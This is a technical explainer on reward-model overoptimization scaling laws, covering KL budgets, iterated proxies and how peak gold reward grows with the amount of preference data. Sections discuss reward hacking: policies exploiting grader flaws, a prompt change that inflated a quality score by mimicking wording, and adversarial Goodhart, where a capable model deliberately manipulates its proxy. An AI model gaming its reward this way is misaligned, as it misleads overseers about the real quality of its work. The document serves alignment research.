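Some of the original findings about model size may not transfer either. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one. Raychev and colleagues used judges that reason before answering, and saw gold ratings peak around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter one. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a larger policy may cover more KL per step. Raychev and colleagues also had only one training run for each curve.

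They also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how well it trained a policy. A judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This makes it hard to predict a new proxy's curve from its accuracy alone.

Proxy curves can also have a different shape. The proxy rewards that Gao and colleagues measured kept growing roughly in proportion to d, but in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and it then levelled off.

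### Replacing the proxy during training

Iterated training, in which developers replace the proxy several times, is a harder test of the reinforcement-learning formula. For k proxies that each cover a distance d/k, the earlier prediction for total gold reward was

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k proxies in turn instead of one raises the gold reward by βd log k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the gold reward at 100 nats is 0.24 with one proxy and 3.71 with four. The second proxy adds 1.73, the third 1.01 and the fourth 0.72.

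The square-root bound gives one limit on k. If gold reward is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, the total cannot exceed 1.414d. At 100 nats, the formula exceeds this bound when k is above 260. At k = 260, each proxy covers only 0.0015 nats, the KL below which the single-proxy formula also exceeds the bound. The formula probably fails at a much smaller k, since Gao and colleagues doubted that it holds near the origin.

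The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Adding them is reasonable if each round pushes the policy in the same direction. Two rounds of 25 nats, each with d = 5, then give d = 10, or 100 nats. If a new proxy corrects the old one's mistakes, the second round may push in an unrelated direction. For normally distributed features, the KL divergences would then add instead, to 50 nats.

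Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and compared several ways of passing data, proxies and policies from one round to the next. The most reliable method trained each new proxy on all comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, so the coefficients evidently changed for the better. The improvements became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

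Because this method restarts the policy, distances from different rounds do not accumulate. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to what the formula describes, but it worked worst. Average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the policy's outputs becoming less varied.

That failure does not refute the formula, because their rounds were long. If every round covers a full distance D instead of d/k, the predicted total is k times the gold reward from one round, which is negative once D passes the point where gold reward returns to its starting level. With the coefficients above, that happens at 122 nats. A proper test would use short rounds and replace each proxy before gold reward peaks.

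### Policies that manipulate the proxy

Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. This is adversarial Goodhart, another of the four types in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, so they advised caution about extrapolating.

Optimization can already find ways to exploit a grader without any deliberate plan. *Optimizing the Score* describes a 2026 case, reported by Wahi, in which a prompt change raised a measure of explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without identifying defects more precisely.

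Such a trick could barely affect the measured curve. Suppose that one response in a million under the reference policy exploits a flaw that gives it the highest proxy reward and an error of 5, and that all other errors are zero. Best-of-1,000 sampling selects such a response for about 0.1% of prompts, so the gap is 0.005. Best-of-60,000 selects one for 6% of prompts, so the gap is 0.29. If a policy learns to use the trick every time, the gap is 5 and its KL divergence is at least 13.8 nats, with equality if it changes nothing else.

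The square-root bound still holds in this example. The standard deviation of the error is only 0.005, but its sub-Gaussian parameter is 0.95, which gives a ceiling of 5.0 at 13.8 nats. A curve fitted to the best-of-n data up to n = 1,000 would not predict the jump. A sample of 10,000 responses would contain an exploit only about 1% of the time, so estimating σ from ordinary samples would usually miss the exploits too.

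### A procedure for extrapolation

The first step is to hold out the highest KL values before choosing a formula. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that checking predictions should be central to any work on scaling laws. In its experiments with Craftax, a game-like environment, the fitted laws were accurate, but the best allocation of computing power did not follow a single law throughout training. For reward curves, the held-out range should cover a substantial part of the d axis. If an experiment reaches n = 60,000, holding out everything above n = 10,000 tests the formula only from d = 2.87 to d = 3.16.

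The next step is to fit several formulas to the remaining data, including at least one that levels off or returns to the starting level. The held-out points are a better guide for choosing between them than R², the share of variation that a fit explains, because several formulas can have a high R². When Aouad and colleagues fitted peak gold reward against the number of comparisons, two different formulas had R² values of 0.992 and 0.990. The held-out points can distinguish the formulas only if their standard errors are smaller than the differences between the formulas' predictions.

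After this test, the next step is to refit the formulas to all the data and report the range of their predictions. In the earlier example, we can adjust the second and third formulas to match the true curve at n = 10 and n = 60,000. Their predictions at 25 nats become 0.94 and 0.89, compared with 0.25 from the first formula. Both now miss the true value at n = 1,000 by 0.05 to 0.07, so precise measurements could rule them out, but with noisy measurements, most of the spread in predictions would remain.

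The range of predictions also helps in choosing a KL budget. Before the data above n = 1,000 were available, the best stopping point would have been 7 nats under the first formula and 23 under the second. Stopping at 7 nats when the second formula is right loses 0.14 in gold reward, while continuing to 23 nats when the first is right loses 0.66, so the earlier stop is safer.

The last step is to check the measured proxy-gold gap against σ√2 × d at every KL value, including those held out, with σ estimated from errors within each prompt. The extrapolated gap should pass the same check, and predicted gold reward should stay above the lowest score the gold model can give. A formula that fails either check has been extrapolated too far, but passing both is weak evidence for it, because all three formulas in the example stay within the limits on gold reward at 25 nats if σ is 1.

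## Predicting the peak from the amount of preference data

Each fitted curve describes only one proxy, so a developer who collects more comparisons and trains a new proxy has to measure a new curve. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients of their curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues instead study the height of the gold-reward peak and argue that it grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

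### A model of selection from comparisons

The model starts from a long list of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a new prompt, each response on the list is a candidate answer with probability p. The dataset records which response has the higher gold reward in each of M pairs.

The reference policy picks among the candidates without any information about their rewards. An informed policy also sees the comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K. Its gain in gold reward then satisfies

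gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The parameter p describes how well comparisons carry over to new prompts. If p = 0.01, one compared response in a hundred is a candidate for the next prompt. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylized measure of this overlap and do not estimate it.

The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality exactly as before, because the reference policy's choice has a normally distributed reward.

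The limit from M starts with a count. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the largest reward above the mean among the compared candidates (or zero if none is above the mean). For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × (reward − mean)) over those candidates. There are at most 2pM of them on average, so

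average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(σ²t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(σ²t²/2)

Taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + σ²t²/2t = log(1 + 2pM)/t + σ²t/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The next table uses p = 0.01. Beyond the KL divergence in the last column, a larger budget no longer raises the ceiling.

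| M | Compared candidates, at most | Ceiling from the data | KL where the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.26σ | 2.6 nats |
| 30,000 | 600 | 3.58σ | 6.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats |

### A policy that approaches the ceiling

To show that the ceiling has the right form, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy. They choose about √(2M) responses, or 774 when M = 300,000, and compare every pair, which reveals the full ranking. For a new prompt, the policy takes a random subset of about e^K ranked candidates, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the best. Choosing the best of s candidates instead of a random one adds at most log s nats of KL divergence. If K is too small to always choose the better of two responses, the policy draws a pair and returns the better one with probability (1 + √K)/2.

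For large budgets and datasets, the gain approaches at least

σ√(2 × min(K, log(p√(2M))))

As M grows with p fixed, log(p√(2M)) approaches half of log(2pM), so the two formulas end up differing by a factor of about √2. The difference can be larger at realistic sizes. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, about eight of the 774 ranked responses are candidates for a given prompt. The best of them is on average 1.36σ above the mean, which is a third of the ceiling.

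The same upper limit holds when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The construction then ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, and the loss from ranking errors tends to zero as M grows. However, if the noise scale equals σ, the proven bound on this loss falls below σ only after more than 10⁷⁰ comparisons. Actual losses would be much smaller, but the theorem does not establish how small.

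### What this implies for the KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget would waste information in the comparisons, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. The budget would grow by 2.3 nats with ten times as many comparisons. For best-of-n, where K is close to log n − 1, n should grow in proportion to M.

The rule gives a growth rate but not a starting value, because p is unknown. For 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 5.7 nats if p = 0.001 and 10.3 nats if p = 0.1. Even with p fixed at 0.01, the construction runs out of candidates at about 2 nats, while the ceiling keeps rising until 8.7 nats. A developer would still need a measured curve at one dataset size to set the budget for another.

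### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, roughly a third of which were about coding. The researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, and the gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs.

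They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Every training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset has two prompts and allows one update, while the largest has 1,000 prompts and allows 500 updates. Because the number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the amount of training increase together, some of the early improvement may come from additional updates. The results also do not show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

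For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and estimated gold reward under best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192. The peak is the highest average gain across these values of n. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting and with labels sampled from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities. Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels.

Taken literally, the model predicts no gain in this experiment, because the test responses never appeared in a comparison. Even if they had, each would have been in only one pair. Winning one comparison raises a response's expected reward by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, so the gain could not exceed that for any M. A real reward model does better because it learns features that many responses share and starts from a pretrained network that already contains some information about quality. The experiment can therefore support the predicted shape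 of the growth, but not the proposed mechanism.

### Square root of log M, or log M?

For each setting, Aouad and colleagues fitted a + b × f(M) to the peaks of ten proxies. With the smallest proxy, exact labels and best-of-n, R² is 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M, compared with about 0.99 for both √(log M) and log M. The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the two logarithmic formulas are much harder to tell apart. The p-values in the table come from paired tests between those two, adjusted for multiple comparisons.

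| Proxy | Labels | Optimizer | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

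With exact labels, the tests favour √(log M) over log M for both larger proxies and both optimizers. For the smallest proxy, the tests cannot distinguish between the two formulas, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy.

Log M and √(log M) are hard to tell apart here because they are almost linearly related over this range. As M increases from 600 to 300,000, log M increases only from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55. If the true peaks lay exactly on a line in √(log M), a line in log M would still have an R² of 0.998 and would miss by at most about 2.5% of the total rise. The best actual fit leaves 0.8% of the variation unexplained, several times the 0.2% that the line in log M would leave in that case.

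More preference data would raise the peak, but slowly. Suppose both formulas match the peaks at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and set the rise between those two peaks to 1. At 3 million comparisons, √(log M) predicts a total rise of 1.30 from the 600-comparison peak, and log M predicts 1.37. At 30 million, the predictions are 1.59 and 1.74.

The choice between the formulas depends partly on the tails of the gold reward. The proof of the data limit also works for sub-gamma rewards, where it adds a term c × log(1 + 2pM) to the ceiling. Growth like log M would then be possible if gold reward had a roughly exponential upper tail. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four test prompts. All four distributions were non-normal and skewed toward low scores, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, so they show no sign of a long upper tail.

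Human labels may not follow either formula. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that loss on tests with deliberately flawed responses fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Loss did not fall on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models. These results concern loss rather than peak gold reward, but they make it risky to assume that more human comparisons would raise the peak as more labels from the gold model did.

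### Peaks at the edge of the grid

If gold reward is still rising at n = 8,192, the highest value on the grid is lower than the true peak. Aouad and colleagues do not list the n for each peak, and they plot full curves only for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy at four dataset sizes. Tilting has the same problem because it reweights the same 8,192 responses, and very strong tilting selects the same response as best-of-8,192.

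The edge of the grid is most likely to affect large proxies with large datasets, since Gao and colleagues found that more parameters and more data both reduce overoptimization. Underestimating those peaks would flatten the right-hand end of the graph and favour √(log M). If the true peaks were exactly linear in log M, underestimating the last of the ten by just 5% of the total rise would make √(log M) fit better. The edge could therefore explain why √(log M) fits better than log M among the larger proxies.

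The missing peak locations also leave the budget rule untested, because the rule is about where gold reward peaks rather than how high. In the best-of-n formula, the height of the peak is α/2 times the d at which it occurs. If α did not depend on M, a height that grew like √(log M) would put the peak at a K proportional to log M, as the rule recommends. But α varied with the amount of data in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

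### Why gold reward never falls in the model

The proxy in the construction is the posterior mean, the expected gold reward of each response given the comparisons. Under any policy that uses only those comparisons, average proxy reward equals average gold reward, so the proxy-gold gap is zero at every K. A larger budget cannot lower the highest proxy reward a policy can reach, so it cannot lower gold reward either. Gold reward rises, then levels off once the policy has used all the information in the comparisons. So the warning about larger budgets does not follow from the theorem.

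A theorem in *Whether or Where?* supports the same point for best-of-n. The curve of average gold reward against n cannot have more turning points than the curve of average gold reward against proxy rank. With a posterior-mean proxy, average gold reward never falls as proxy rank increases, so it never falls as n increases either.

The measured fall must come from proxies that are not calibrated in this way. Ordinary training gives each response a single best-fitting score and does not necessarily pull that score toward the average when the data contain little information about that kind of response. Recalibrating by a constant cannot correct this.

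For example, suppose gold reward is standard normal and the proxy matches it exactly for 99% of responses. The other 1% are a kind of response that no comparison covered, and the trained proxy's scores for them are unrelated to their quality, with a standard deviation of 3. The posterior mean would be zero for all of them.

| n | Gold reward, trained proxy | Gold reward, posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
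| 10 | 1.49 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 3.85 |

Both proxies use the same information, and the trained proxy's error is sub-Gaussian. More comparisons would cover some of the missing 1%, so the peak would come later and be higher. The peak can therefore also grow with M in this way, and this growth need not follow √(log M).

*Whether or Where?* reports a real case with a similar pattern. A Tulu reward model scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. With both the question and the answer as input, accuracy peaked at n = 64, and the top 1% of answers by score were correct more often than average. With only the answer as input, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256, and the top 1% were correct less often than average.

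*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related selection model in which gold reward can fall below its starting level. It assumes that fully optimizing an arbitrary reward does much more harm than acting at random, and shows that a proxy is then safe to optimize fully only if it contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. With limited optimization, even a proxy containing very little information can improve on the starting level.
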